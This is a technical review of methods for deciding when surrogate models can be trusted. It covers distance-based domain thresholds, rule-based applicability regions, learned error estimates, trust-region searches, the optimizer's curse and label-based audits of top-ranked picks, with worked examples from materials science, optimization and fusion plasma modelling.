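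Predicting better than the mean is a weak requirement. In the sine example, the line meets the single-residual standard up to x = 1.75, where it predicts 1.51 and the true value is 0.98.

Schultz and colleagues split the data in two ways to get control cases. One is the usual random division into fifths. In the other, they sort the cases into two or three clusters of similar inputs, resample each cluster, and hold out one whole cluster at a time, which gives control cases much farther from the training data. They pool all the control cases and, for the two group standards, sort them by d into ten groups of about equal size.

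A threshold accepts every case with a lower d. *Precision* is the share of accepted cases that are reliable, and *recall* is the share of reliable cases that the threshold accepts. A lower threshold usually raises precision and always lowers recall or leaves it unchanged. They chose the threshold with the highest F1, which combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If 60 of 100 control cases are reliable and a threshold accepts 50 cases, 45 of them reliable, precision is 0.90, recall is 0.75 and F1 is 0.82. If the threshold accepts all 100 cases, precision is 0.60, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.75. So when most cases are reliable, a threshold that rejects nothing gets a fairly high F1. A user who cares more about avoiding unreliable predictions than about keeping reliable ones can instead choose the threshold with the highest recall at a required precision.

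### What the thresholds achieved

They tested the procedure on four materials datasets and one artificial dataset, Friedman. On each, they trained a random forest and ensembles of neural networks, support vector machines and linear models, giving 20 combinations of dataset and model type.

F1 ranged from 0.71 to 1.00 under the chemical standard, which needs no labels for the predicted property. The score separated reactor steels from unrelated alloys perfectly. It did worst on the diffusion of impurities through metals, where the lanthanides looked closer to the training data than expected. Reaching 95% precision there required lowering the threshold from almost 1 to 0.45, which would have rejected 80% of the suitable materials.

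F1 was 1.00 in 16 of the 20 combinations when reliability was judged by grouped error. When it was judged by the accuracy of the uncertainty estimates, F1 was 1.00 in 9 combinations and above 0.7 in 11. For the linear ensemble on the Friedman data, no group met the uncertainty standard, so there was no group that a threshold should accept.

Single residuals were much harder to sort. The table shows the results for the random forests.

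| Dataset | Share of control cases reliable (single residual) | Precision | Recall | Precision (grouped error) | Recall (grouped error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion in metals | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Friedman (artificial) | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Embrittlement of reactor steel | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Strength of steel | 0.64 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
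| Superconducting temperature | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.61 |

In the last three rows, the best threshold for single residuals accepts essentially everything. For the superconductors, the precision of 0.62 is just the share of control cases that were reliable to begin with. The same thing happened in 7 of the 20 combinations. An F1 score above 0.7, which Schultz and colleagues point out for nearly all the single-residual results, doesn't necessarily mean the threshold is useful, because a rule that rejects nothing would get the superconductor forest's 0.77.

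The distance score still contains some information in these cases. Precision averaged over all thresholds was 0.79 for the superconductor forest, and it exceeded the share of reliable cases in all 20 combinations. Maximizing F1 is a poor way to choose the threshold here. A user who wants precision above 0.62 can get it by lowering the threshold and accepting lower recall.

Part of the gap between single and grouped errors comes from chance. A bad model sometimes has a smaller error on a single point than a good model does, so no score could sort single residuals perfectly. Averaging over a group removes most of this noise.

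The grouping also favours the score, d, because the groups are formed using d and the test is whether d separates them. Schultz and colleagues concede that this is a form of data leakage, meaning that information about the score enters the standard used to evaluate it. They consider the effect modest, and cite the chemical and single-residual results, which don't depend on groups, as evidence that leakage doesn't explain most of the success. They also attribute the perfect scores to how they grouped the cases, and warn that choosing a threshold to maximize F1 can overfit.

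When the ten groups are ordered by d, a single threshold separates them perfectly if their error rises above the limit once and stays above it. The F1 scores of 1.00 are therefore good evidence that average error rises with d, but weak evidence that the threshold will classify individual predictions well.

The threshold also depends on how strict the standard is. For the random forest on the Friedman data, lowering the limit for a single residual from 1 to 0.25 times the labels' average absolute deviation from their mean reduced the best threshold from 1.00 to 0.74, with a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.73. Lowering the limit to 0.01 reduced the threshold to 0.27 and precision to 0.19, because almost all the cases then failed the standard and distance couldn't be used to pick out the few that were nearly exact.

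### Two searches for new materials

Jacobs, Schultz and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning Materials Properties with Accurate Predictions, Uncertainty Estimates, Domain Guidance*, applied the procedure to random forests for 33 material properties. It classified more than 80% of the control data correctly for 30 properties by grouped error and for 25 by honest uncertainty. It classified more than 90% correctly for 20 properties by grouped error and for 12 by honest uncertainty.

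They then used some of the models to search 19 million perovskite oxides for fuel-cell catalysts. Checking the domain of the stability model alone removed half of the candidates, including about 517,000 that the model predicted to be stable. Of the 12,530 candidates that passed the checks on stability and catalytic activity, only 177 were inside the domain of the thermal expansion model, which was trained on just 137 cases. When several models are applied in sequence, the one with the smallest training set can limit how many candidates remain.

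Meng, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) applied the procedure with a stricter standard in *Accelerated Discovery of Materials with Extreme Work Functions through Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Fidelity Screening*. The work function is the energy needed to pull an electron out of a material's surface, and very low or very high values are useful in electronics. They trained a random forest on 58,332 surfaces with work functions calculated by density functional theory (DFT), a quantum-mechanical method. They set the cut-off at d = 0.97, where the grouped RMSE is about half the labels' standard deviation, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.75 instead of 0.

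On the control data, the cut-off wrongly accepted only 0.64% of all cases. Its reported accuracy is 95.4%, although the two parts given, 84% rightly accepted and 9.4% rightly rejected, add up to 93.4%. Only about 10% of the control cases were out of domain, so accepting everything would have been right about 90% of the time. Overall accuracy is therefore less useful than the share of out-of-domain cases the cut-off caught, which was about 94%.

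They started from about 5.5 million compounds and predicted the work functions of some 11 million surfaces of metallic materials. The cut-off kept about 95% of the surfaces. After several more rounds of selection, they ran DFT calculations on about 1,500 surfaces and found 209 with work functions below 2.0 eV and 227 above 6.0 eV.

These finds are useful, but we can't tell how much the cut-off contributed to them, because Meng and colleagues ran no DFT calculations on the surfaces it rejected. The cut-off may also have excluded some of the surfaces they were looking for, since every training surface with a work function above 7 eV was out of domain.

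### Regions defined by rules

A distance threshold draws the same boundary for every model that uses the same features. Sutton, Boley and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying domains of applicability of machine learning models for materials science*, instead start from one model's errors on control data and search for simple conditions under which they are small. Each condition limits one feature, and a case must meet all of them. The search maximizes

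impact = coverage × (average error overall − average error inside),

where coverage here means the share of cases that meet the conditions. If the average error is 10, a region that holds half the cases with an error of 6 has an impact of 2. A region that holds a tenth of the cases with an error of 1 has an impact of only 0.9, so the search prefers the first. Including coverage also makes it harder for the search to settle on a handful of cases that the model got right by luck.

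They tested the method on four models that predict the formation energies of 3,000 oxides of aluminium, gallium and indium. The models use the same type of regression but describe crystals differently. Three use descriptions known as MBTR, SOAP and n-gram, and the fourth uses only averaged properties of the atoms. They trained the models on 2,400 oxides, leaving 600. They then searched for conditions on 500 of these and measured the errors on the other 100. They did this for each of six different splits of the 600.

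The table gives errors in meV per metal atom. A large error is one above 24.9 meV, which is half the average energy gap between the most stable crystal structure and the next most stable one. Errors of that size can make the model rank the wrong structure as most stable.

| Description of the crystal | MAE, all cases | Share inside the region | MAE inside | Large errors, all cases | Large errors inside |
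|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBTR | 14.2 | 44% | 7.6 | 12.8% | 1.7% |
| SOAP | 14.1 | 78% | 11.7 | 13.3% | 9.0% |
| n-gram | 14.7 | 52% | 10.2 | 16.2% | 10.8% |
| Averaged atomic properties | 65.5 | 85% | 60.2 | not given | not given |

The first three models have similar overall errors, but only MBTR has a region where large errors are rare. The fourth model has no useful region because its features are the same for different structures with the same composition.

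The rules are easy to read. For MBTR, the crystal's repeating unit must contain at least 50 atoms, the angle between its two longest sides must be at most 98.83°, and the average distance between aluminium and neighbouring oxygen atoms must be at most 2.06 Å. Readable rules can help a modeller find the cause of the errors. The rule for SOAP, for example, excluded long, thin units, whose longest side was more than 3.87 times the shortest. SOAP described each atom's surroundings only out to 10 Å. When Sutton and colleagues extended this to 30 Å, longer than any unit in the data, that condition disappeared from the rule.

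Rules can also exclude regions where training data are plentiful but predictions are poor. In an artificial example, the noise in the labels grew along one of two features. The rules for two flexible models excluded the noisy side, including values close to the centre of the data, where any distance score would be low.

A rule may not keep the model near its training data. The MBTR rule sets a minimum number of atoms but no maximum, so a crystal with 10,000 atoms in its repeating unit could pass. Sutton and colleagues drew all their control data at random from one family of oxides, so the low errors apply to other oxides of that kind. For anything else, a user would also need a distance score.

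The search can also find different rules on different samples. It found the MBTR and SOAP rules in four of the six splits each and the n-gram rule in five. The error inside each region is averaged over only the splits where the search found that region's rule.

### An error estimate for every query

A threshold or rule gives only a yes or no, but control data can also be used to train a second model that predicts the first model's error at each input. *Quantifying Local Model Validity using Active Learning* (2024) proposes comparing this predicted error with a limit, such as one set by a regulation. Learning the errors requires extra labels, so the method uses active learning to reduce the number needed. In tests on standard validation problems, a relatively small amount of data was enough to distinguish valid predictions from invalid ones.

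Nguyen, Serino and colleagues (2026), in *GeoQ*, developed an error model for surrogates of physical simulations. It builds on a simple bound. If the true function never changes faster than L₁ per unit of distance and the surrogate never faster than L₂, the error E at a query x is limited by the error at any labelled case a:

E(x) ≤ E(a) + (L₁ + L₂) ‖x − a‖.

In the sine example, L₁ is 1 and L₂ is 0.865. Using the training point at x = 1, the bound at x = 3 is 0.02 + 1.865 × 2 = 3.75, and the actual error is 2.45. Using the training point at x = 0.5, the bound at x = 0.75 is 0.51, and the actual error is 0.03. The bound holds at both points but is too loose to be useful at x = 0.75. L₁ is also usually unknown for a real simulation.

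GeoQ therefore keeps the first term and learns the second from control data:

1. Divide the training data into folds, usually clusters of similar inputs. For each fold, train a temporary surrogate on the others and record its errors on the fold.
2. For each held-out case, find the nearest case or cases that the temporary surrogate trained on. Record how much larger the held-out case's error is than theirs, or zero if it is smaller.
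3. Train a second network to predict the 95th percentile of this excess from the direction and distance between the case and those neighbours, and from how thinly the training data are spread around it.
4. For a new query, add the predicted excess to the known error of its nearest training cases.

The second network can also be unreliable for some queries, so GeoQ includes a support score, which measures how closely a query's position relative to its neighbours resembles the positions in step 3. Queries that score worse than the 95th percentile of the control cases fall outside what Nguyen and colleagues call the safe region.

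GeoQ was tested on four problems. Coverage in the table is the share of errors no larger than the estimate, and the target is 95%.

| Problem | Split conformal, all cases | GeoQ, all cases | Share of cases in the safe region | GeoQ, safe region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forrester function, a one-dimensional test curve | 49.0% | 80.4% | 58.2% | 100% |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a chaotic system | 84.0% | 86.8% | 90.0% | 89.1% |
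| Ten-day weather forecasts | 92.1% | 90.2% | 100% | 90.2% |
| Mixing of two gases after a shock wave | 99.0% | 100% | 95.9% | 100% |

GeoQ's largest advantage is on the Forrester function, where the surrogate was trained on the middle half of the range and tested on all of it. Split conformal prediction gave every query the same interval, so it failed on nearly all the queries outside the middle, while GeoQ's estimates grew with distance. About half of the test points were inside the training range, so a safe region containing 58% of them probably extends only slightly beyond it. Coverage in the safe region is perfect largely because the difficult cases are excluded.

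On the chaotic system and the weather forecasts, coverage stayed below 95% even in the safe region. The support score set aside none of the weather cases, even though their coverage fell short. So a good support score doesn't guarantee the stated coverage, as Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge. GeoQ also takes much longer to prepare, because it needs a temporary surrogate for every fold. Training took 12.5 hours on the gas-mixing problem, compared with one hour for split conformal prediction.

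### Choosing the control data

All of these methods assume that errors on the control data resemble errors on future cases. The control data therefore have to differ from the training data in the way that future cases will. Meng and colleagues tested their work-function model with three choices of control data:

| Control data | MAE |
|---|---|
| Surfaces chosen at random | 0.104 eV |
| All surfaces of materials left out of training | 0.12 eV |
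| Surfaces with work functions below 2 eV or above 10 eV, all left out of training | 1.87 eV |

The type of model is the same each time, but the last error is 18 times the first. A random split suits a user who will predict more surfaces of materials already in the data. If the user will predict new materials, the test has to hold out whole materials, because surfaces of the same material resemble each other. The third split suits a user who hopes to find values more extreme than any in the training data. A random forest can't predict such values, because its predictions are averages of training labels.

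Meng and colleagues consider the second split closest to their use. That is reasonable for most of the surfaces they screened, but less so for those with extreme work functions, which they were looking for. Their final model did train on some surfaces like these, so its error on them is probably between the second figure and the third.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend random folds when new queries will fall among the training data, and folds made of clusters, time periods or physical regimes when they won't. If a model will forecast next year's batches, the control data should be the latest batches, and all the training data should come from earlier ones. If it will be used on a new machine, the control data should be all the data from some of the existing machines, and the model should be trained only on the others.

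Holding out clusters doesn't always put the control cases far enough from the training data. Schultz and colleagues generated a version of the Friedman data without distinct clusters, so every held-out cluster bordered on the training data. The control cases were then too similar to the training data to show where the model fails, and the procedure didn't produce a sensible threshold.

Holding out too much or too little data at a time can lower coverage. On the chaotic system, GeoQ's coverage was 55% with two folds, 87% with five and 81% with twenty. With two folds, the temporary surrogates lose about half of their training data and become unlike the surrogate they stand in for. With twenty, the held-out cases are too close to the remaining training data. Nguyen and colleagues compared these settings using labels from the test period, which a user wouldn't have when setting up the method.

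A threshold's precision also depends on the mix of near and far cases. Suppose a threshold accepts 90% of reliable cases and 10% of unreliable ones. If half of the control cases are reliable, its precision is 90%. If only a tenth of future cases are reliable, its precision falls to 50%, because it accepts as many cases from the much larger unreliable group as from the reliable one. In Schultz and colleagues' procedure, the mix depends on how many random splits and how many cluster splits the modeller pools. A user who expects mostly unfamiliar cases should weight the control data accordingly or set a lower threshold.

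The cases used to set a threshold shouldn't also be used to measure how well it works. Sutton and colleagues set aside 100 cases for this measurement, and the error on those inside the MBTR region was 7.6 meV, the same as on the cases used to find the region. Schultz and colleagues calculated their published precision and recall on the same control cases they used to set the threshold, so those figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

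No split of the existing labels can reproduce a difference that is absent from all of them. If every training site is free of frost, every held-out cluster is too. The same is true of a change of data source. GeoQ's estimates apply to the simulator that produced the labels, and Nguyen and colleagues state that the estimates don't account for differences between that simulator and another simulator or an experiment.

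## Models that choose the cases they are used on

When a user picks the candidate that a surrogate ranks best, the surrogate's errors help determine which case it is used on. Suppose someone uses the straight line fitted to five points of a sine curve to find the x between 0.5 and 3 with the highest y. The line keeps rising, so they pick x = 3, where it predicts 2.59. The true value is 0.14, the lowest in the range. The line's MAE on control cases drawn at random from the same range would be about 0.78, less than a third of its error at x = 3.

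### Checking every step against the true function

The trust-region method limits this damage by moving the search only a short distance before obtaining a new label. Ullmann, Ehring and colleagues (2025), in *A Trust-Region Framework for Optimization Using Hermite Kernel Surrogate Models*, describe the general version:

1. Build a surrogate around the current point.
2. Find a point within a given radius where the surrogate predicts a good improvement.
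3. Evaluate the true function there, and divide the actual improvement by the predicted one. Call the ratio ρ.
4. If ρ is at least 0.9, move to the new point and double the radius. If ρ is between 0.1 and 0.9, move but keep the radius. If ρ is below 0.1, stay put and halve the radius.

Suppose the sine search starts at x = 1 with a radius of 0.5 and, for simplicity, keeps the same line throughout. The line predicts that moving to 1.5 will raise y by 0.43. The actual rise is 0.16, so ρ is 0.36 and the search moves. The line predicts another rise of 0.43 at x = 2, but y falls by 0.09, so the search stays at 1.5 and halves the radius. Every later step fails too, because the line is much steeper than the curve near 1.5. The search ends at x = 1.5, where y is 0.997, just below its maximum of 1. Without the checks, it would have ended with y at 0.14.

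The radius depends on how well the surrogate has just predicted, so the method needs no distance score. Ullmann and colleagues combine the two ideas in a region that contains every point where a mathematical bound on the surrogate's error, divided by the prediction, stays below a limit. This region can extend further in directions where the surrogate has more data. The search can also use the bound to reject some proposals without running the simulation, when even the best value within the bound isn't good enough. But the bound includes a measure of the true function's complexity, which is generally unknown. In their experiments, they use the surrogate's complexity instead, which is never larger, so the computed bound can be too small.

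Halving the radius helps only if the surrogate is more accurate in the smaller region. Bian and Xie (2026), in *Why and When Neural Networks Improve Local Approximation in Optimization*, measured this for small neural networks trained on points from regions of different sizes. The typical error in the network's slope fell from 157% of the true slope at a radius of 3.2 to 7.5% at about 0.07, but only to 5.5% at 0.01. Below a certain size, most of the error came from imperfect training, which a smaller region doesn't fix.

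### Predicting which proposals will succeed

Bian and Xie also compared two ways of using a surrogate, here a neural network, in a search for a function's minimum. Their basic search estimates the slope of a function of n variables from n + 1 evaluations, then steps downhill. It solved 67 of 117 problems to high accuracy. The problems were made from 13 functions, each in three sizes and with three starting points. The search solved 84 when a network trained on its path proposed extra steps and it kept only those that lowered the true function. It solved 65 when the network's slope replaced the measured one. An established program that uses quadratic formulas instead of a neural network solved 103, so the network mainly made up for a weak basic search.

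Since each rejected proposal wastes an evaluation, Bian and Xie looked for a way to predict when proposals would fail. They had planned to use the geometry of the training points, because they expected a network trained on redundant points to be unreliable. They recorded several diagnostics over 3,202 iterations and compared them with the share of proposals accepted under the true function.

| Diagnostic | Rank correlation with the share accepted |
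|---|---|
| Steepness of the network relative to the measured slope | −0.492 |
| Share accepted in the previous iteration | +0.465 |
| Network's error on its own training data | −0.394 |
| Overlap between successive training sets | −0.097 |
| Spacing of the points tried along one direction | −0.063 |
| Number of directions the training points cover | −0.029 |

The last three, the geometric diagnostics, were nearly useless, so Bian and Xie used measured model quality instead. On average, 48% of proposals were accepted under the true function in the quarter of iterations where the network was least steep relative to the measured slope, compared with 4.5% in the quarter where it was steepest.

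This is weaker evidence against distance scores than it may appear. The geometric diagnostics describe how the training points are arranged and don't measure how far a proposal is from those points. The training points also nearly always covered all the directions, so the number of directions covered hardly varied.

Even the good diagnostics didn't improve the search. When Bian and Xie switched the network off whenever it was steeper than the measured slope, the search solved 97 problems instead of 109. A problem counts as solved relative to the best result among the methods compared, so these counts differ from the earlier ones. A rejected proposal uses one evaluation, while an accepted one saves the n + 1 evaluations needed to estimate a new slope, where n is the number of variables. With eight variables, a proposal is worth trying if its chance of success exceeds one in nine, and proposals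 succeeded more often than that even in the least promising quarter of iterations.

Checking proposals against the true function also requires labels precise enough to show an improvement. Bian and Xie tested the methods on a simulated warehouse with random demand, where a single run had a standard deviation of 3.5 around a cost of 222. The basic search typically failed to reduce the cost, with or without the network. A version that averaged ten runs per evaluation reduced the cost by a median of 10.4. Adding the network to that version made no measurable difference.

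### Taking the top of a ranking

Unlike a trust-region search, many searches can't get a new label at every step. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) describes methods that fit a surrogate to a fixed set of labelled cases, search for the inputs with the best predictions, and submit only one or a few for real evaluation. Their success depends on whether the surrogate is reliable on the candidates the search visits, which may differ greatly from a random sample.

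*WingBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that design aircraft wings, explains why the candidate with the highest predicted score tends to score lower than predicted. A candidate's predicted score is its true score plus an error. Even if the errors average zero over all candidates, a candidate is more likely to come first if its error is positive. Smith and Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. It gets worse with more candidates or a larger error variance. In *WingBench*, the variance is largest away from the training data, which is where the search for better wings leads.

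A high R² doesn't rule out even the worst possible choice, as Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, prove with a simple example. Suppose 500 of 1,000 candidates have a true value of 1 and the other 500 have a true value of 0. A surrogate predicts 999 of them exactly, but gives one of the worthless candidates a score of 1.1. Its R² is

1 − 1.1² / (1,000 × 0.25) = 0.995,

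yet the search picks the worthless candidate. Conversely, a surrogate that predicts 0 and 3 for two candidates worth 0 and 1 has an R² of −7 and picks the right one. What matters is the order. Ma and Zhao show that a surrogate's choice is within ε of the best in every possible pool of candidates if, and only if, the surrogate ranks any two candidates correctly whenever their true values differ by more than ε.

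They also give bounds on how much the surrogate over-predicts its top pick on average. Let σ be the scale of the errors and N the number of candidates. The upper bound is

2σ√(ln N).

The bound holds if each candidate's error averages zero and large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, even if the errors depend on each other. For N = 1,000, the bound is 5.3σ. An intermediate step in the proof gives a tighter bound of σ√(2 ln(N + 1)), which is 3.7σ for the same N.

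The lower bound is

(1 − 1/e) σ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N),

where Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability 1/N. For N = 1,000 this is 0.632 × 3.09σ, or 1.95σ. It applies when all the candidates are equally good and their errors are independent and normal, so that the ranking consists entirely of error. In that case the exact average is also known, and the table gives it alongside the bounds.

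| Candidates | Lower bound | Average for equal candidates | Tighter upper bound | Simple upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.81σ | 1.54σ | 2.19σ | 3.03σ |
| 100 | 1.47σ | 2.51σ | 3.04σ | 4.29σ |
| 1,000 | 1.95σ | 3.24σ | 3.72σ | 5.26σ |

If a model predicts a material's strength with a standard error of 10 MPa, the highest prediction among 1,000 equally strong materials will on average be 32 MPa too high. This overestimate is smaller when the materials' true strengths differ by much more than the errors, because the highest prediction then depends more on true strength than on error.

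The upper bound does not account for systematic errors. At x = 3, the sine line over-predicts by 2.45 however many candidates the user screens. Outside the training data, a model may be wrong in the same direction over a whole region, so the over-prediction can be much larger than the upper bound.

Labels for randomly drawn candidates can be misleading about the candidates a model will pick. Suppose 1% of candidates are over-predicted by more than the user can tolerate. A pool of 100 then has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of containing at least one. The search will pick one 63% of the time if over-predicted candidates always rise to the top of the ranking, but never if they stay in the middle. Ma and Zhao found two linear models, built the same way, with almost the same share of over-predicted candidates (24.7% and 25.2%). In pools of 1,000, the first model never picked an over-predicted candidate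 and the second always did.

### Predictions may propose, labels must certify

Under Ma and Zhao's remedy, predictions may freely influence which candidates to try next. But any conclusion a user will rely on, such as which candidate is best, how good it is, or whether the search can stop, must come from labels alone.

Under this rule, a bad surrogate can waste evaluations, but it provably can't make certified conclusions wrong more often than the stated error rate. The proof holds for any surrogate, even one designed to mislead, because the confidence intervals behind the conclusions are computed without its predictions.

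Suppose a program without the rule has two candidates worth 0 and 1, but its surrogate predicts 1 and 0. In every round, the program records these predictions as if they were new measurements. The averages stay at 1 and 0 while the confidence intervals shrink as the records accumulate, so the program eventually certifies the worthless candidate without having measured either one. Ma and Zhao's rule leaves predictions out of the certificate altogether, but the example doesn't rule out other methods that use labelled data to calibrate predictions before including them.

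Ma and Zhao tested the rule on a search for the best settings of a machine-learning program. With a surrogate trained on representative settings, the search reached a target quality after 94 evaluations, compared with 204 for random search. With a surrogate trained only on the worse half of the settings, the search was slower than random search for most of the budget, but it still reported measured values. When they used that second surrogate to choose settings without any check, it predicted a score of 0.43, but the actual score was 0.34.

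Full certification can take a very large number of evaluations. In a version of this task with noisy evaluations, it took an average of 480,555 evaluations to certify that the chosen setting was worse than the best of all 1,152 by at most 5% of the objective's range. The search that only recommended the best setting it had measured used 340. Ma and Zhao prove that if a label for one item gives no information about the others, predictions can't reduce the number of labels needed to certify the best item on a fixed list. Predictions can reduce the number of labels needed when the goal is to find some candidate that is good enough and new candidates are free to generate.

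### Auditing only the top picks

To find out how good a surrogate's choices are, Ma and Zhao propose imitating the search:

1. Draw a pool of candidates from the same source, and of the same size, as in the real search.
2. Take the candidate with the highest prediction.
3. Obtain its label, and no others.
4. Repeat with new pools.

The audit can set a floor under the value of future picks. With 120 rounds, the user sorts the 120 labels and takes the twelfth lowest as the floor. Ma and Zhao prove that, with at least 95% confidence, no more than 20% of later picks will fall below it. This guarantee would fail only if fewer than 12 of the 120 audited picks came from the worst 20% of possible picks, when the expected number is 24. The chance of that is well under 1%, so the stated confidence is cautious. The proof needs no assumption about the surrogate, so the guarantee holds even for a poor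 surrogate, though its floor will be low.

A second use is to put an upper limit on how often the surrogate over-predicts its picks. If none of the audited picks is over-predicted, about 300 are enough to show with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 1%. With pools of 100, showing the same thing from randomly drawn candidates would take about 30,000 labels. In the worst case, any over-predicted candidate in the pool becomes the pick, so the rate among candidates would have to be at most 1 in 10,000.

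The most demanding use of an audit is to certify that the pick is nearly the best in its pool. Each round needs two labels, one for the pick and one for a fresh candidate, to check whether the fresh candidate is better by more than a tolerance. For pools of 100, an allowed failure rate of 10% and 95% confidence, this takes at least 5,990 labels. Ma and Zhao prove that for every audit offering this guarantee, the number of labels needed grows in proportion to the pool size divided by the allowed failure rate. The floor is therefore more practical for most users.

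### Tests where every answer is known

Ma and Zhao used three tasks in which they had every candidate's label. Two were searches for the best settings of a machine-learning program, with 1,152 and 576 candidates. The third was NAS-Bench-201, a public collection of 15,625 neural-network designs with known accuracies at classifying images. On each task they trained six types of surrogate, either on representative candidates or only on candidates from the worse half, which gave 432 fitted models in total.

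They measured each model's average regret, where regret is the true value of the best candidate in a pool of 100 minus the true value of the model's pick. They compared how well R² and the two-label audit ranked the models by regret. The table gives the size of each rank correlation.

| Task | Training data | R² | Audit with 120 rounds | Audit with thousands of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,152 settings | representative | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
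| 1,152 settings | worse half | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 576 settings | representative | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| 576 settings | worse half | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| 15,625 network designs | representative | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 15,625 network designs | worse half | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.97 |

The last column mostly confirms that the audit measures what it should, since an audit with thousands of rounds is nearly a direct measurement of the surrogate's choices. The 120-round column is the fairer comparison, and the audit still beat R² every time there. R² was a reasonable guide on the first task and a poor one on the third, and its value did not indicate whether it was a good guide for a given task.

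The audit also did better than a conformal interval based on random control data. Ma and Zhao used 120 labels for each method to set a floor that at most 20% of cases should fall below. On random candidates, 12 to 23% fell below the conformal floor, about as intended. On the top picks from pools of 100, across 16 combinations of task, model and training data, 0 to 99% fell below the conformal floor and 4 to 15% fell below the audit's floor. The conformal guarantee doesn't cover top picks because it applies to candidates drawn at random.

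Distance scores identified bad linear models well but failed for ensembles of decision trees. Ma and Zhao trained 60 models of each type on the first task, and called a model bad if it over-predicted more than half of its picks from pools of 1,000. For each model they measured how far its ten highest-ranked candidates were from the nearest training point. A randomly chosen bad linear model had a larger distance than a randomly chosen good one 97% of the time. For the tree ensembles the figure was 35%, where 50% is chance, but it is uncertain because only seven of the ensembles were bad. Linear models go wrong by extending a slope too far, as the sine line does, whereas the tree ensembles over-predicted top-ranked candidates that were not far from the data.

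The largest saving was in the search for network designs in the top 1%. Random search needs an average of 100 evaluations to find one. Ma and Zhao used a surrogate to screen 100 designs at a time and evaluated only the one it selected. That design was in the top 1% about a quarter of the time, so they needed about four evaluations per success, a 25-fold saving. This figure excludes the 200 labels used to train the surrogate and the 120 used to audit it. With those included, the saving is sixfold for a campaign that finds 25 such designs and 14-fold for one that finds 100.

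Because every pick gets its own label, the saving comes from the surrogate's ranking, while the audit estimates beforehand how good the picks are likely to be. Random search is also a weak baseline, and Ma and Zhao acknowledge that a better search without a pre-trained surrogate could narrow the gap.

### What the audit can't promise

These tests required tasks with known answers, which most real searches don't have. A 120-round audit with two labels per round can use up to 240 evaluations, about 40% of the number needed to evaluate every candidate in the 576-candidate task. The method makes more sense when there are millions of candidates, but then nobody can check how close its picks came to the best.

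The certificate that a pick is nearly the best is also conservative. It counts a failure whenever a fresh candidate beats the pick, even if the surrogate would have chosen that candidate from the pool. With a perfect surrogate and a pool of 99, the fresh candidate is the best of the 100 in 1% of rounds. The certificate multiplies this rate by 100, the number of candidates, so its bound on the failure rate can approach 100% even though a perfect surrogate never fails. Tolerating small differences lowers the bound, but in one artificial task with several nearly equal peaks, the bound for a perfect surrogate was still about 73%. Failing this audit therefore doesn't prove that a surrogate chooses badly.

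More training can help a surrogate pass, but it matters which cases the user labels. In another artificial task, the certificate could be obtained after labelling 600 random candidates. Labelling the candidates with the highest predictions took 1,800 labels, because the model learned little about the regions it had ranked low. Starting with the highest predictions worked better when Ma and Zhao took perfect predictions and artificially raised some of them. Correcting the highest first restored the certificate after 50 to 530 corrections, while correcting predictions at random hadn't restored it after 6,400. The errors in that test were scattered and each correction removed one, so correcting the highest predictions first removed the harmful errors first.

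An audit applies only to the fitted model and the source of candidates that the user tested. Ma and Zhao treat an audit's approval as void once the user retrains the model, since models built the same way can behave in opposite ways. The approval also ends when the candidates or the quantity of interest change.

They tested the effect of changing the pools by replacing more and more of the original network designs with weak ones. At most 20% of picks should have fallen below the old floors. This held until weak designs had replaced about a fifth of the originals, but when they had replaced 39%, up to 27% of picks fell below the floor. A new audit with 120 labels restored the guarantee in all 48 cases. New audits also worked in all 24 cases where the designs had to classify a different set of images, although the designs ranked very similarly on the old and new images (rank correlations of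 0.93 to 0.97).

Users rarely know how far the candidates have shifted, so Ma and Zhao recommend repeating the audit after any change. Their guarantees cover searches that end in a single choice, but not yet learning processes in which one wrongly trusted prediction affects later decisions.

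## What to do when a prediction is flagged

When a score flags a prediction as unreliable, the user has five options. The table lists them in rough order of cost.

| Response | New labels needed | What it repairs | What it leaves wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to answer | None | Keeps a doubtful number out of the decision | The user still has no answer |
| Run the physics code or the experiment | One for each flagged case | Replaces that prediction with a label | Bad predictions that nothing flagged |
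| Recalibrate | Tens, once | The average coverage of the intervals | The predictions themselves |
| Fine-tune | Tens to thousands | Predictions in the target setting | Faults in the model's inputs |
| Retrain from scratch | Often thousands, though old labels may do | Faults in the inputs or the type of model | Regions that still have no labels |

### A surrogate for the edge of a fusion plasma

In *A trust layer for fast pedestal-stability surrogates*, Vakhshouri (2026) tried all five on models of fusion plasmas. Vakhshouri works for dataquanta LLC, which funded the study and built some of its surrogates. The plasma in a tokamak has a pedestal, a thin layer at its edge where the pressure drops steeply. If the drop is too steep, disturbances called peeling-ballooning modes grow, and designers want to know how fast. Physics codes take minutes to hours to calculate this growth rate for one equilibrium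 (a balanced state of the plasma). Surrogates take milliseconds, but a company designing a new device will mostly need predictions for equilibria unlike any in the training data.

Most of the tests use a public set of 38,879 simulated equilibria modelled on JET, a European tokamak. The MISHKA code calculated the growth rates, which range from 0 (stable) to 0.59. The main surrogate is an ensemble of five simple neural networks with 90% conformal intervals.

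Vakhshouri pre-registered the main tests, writing down the hypotheses and the criteria for passing them before seeing any results. This prevents a researcher from later choosing whichever test gives the most favorable result. But the pre-registration is available only on request, so most readers have to take it on trust.

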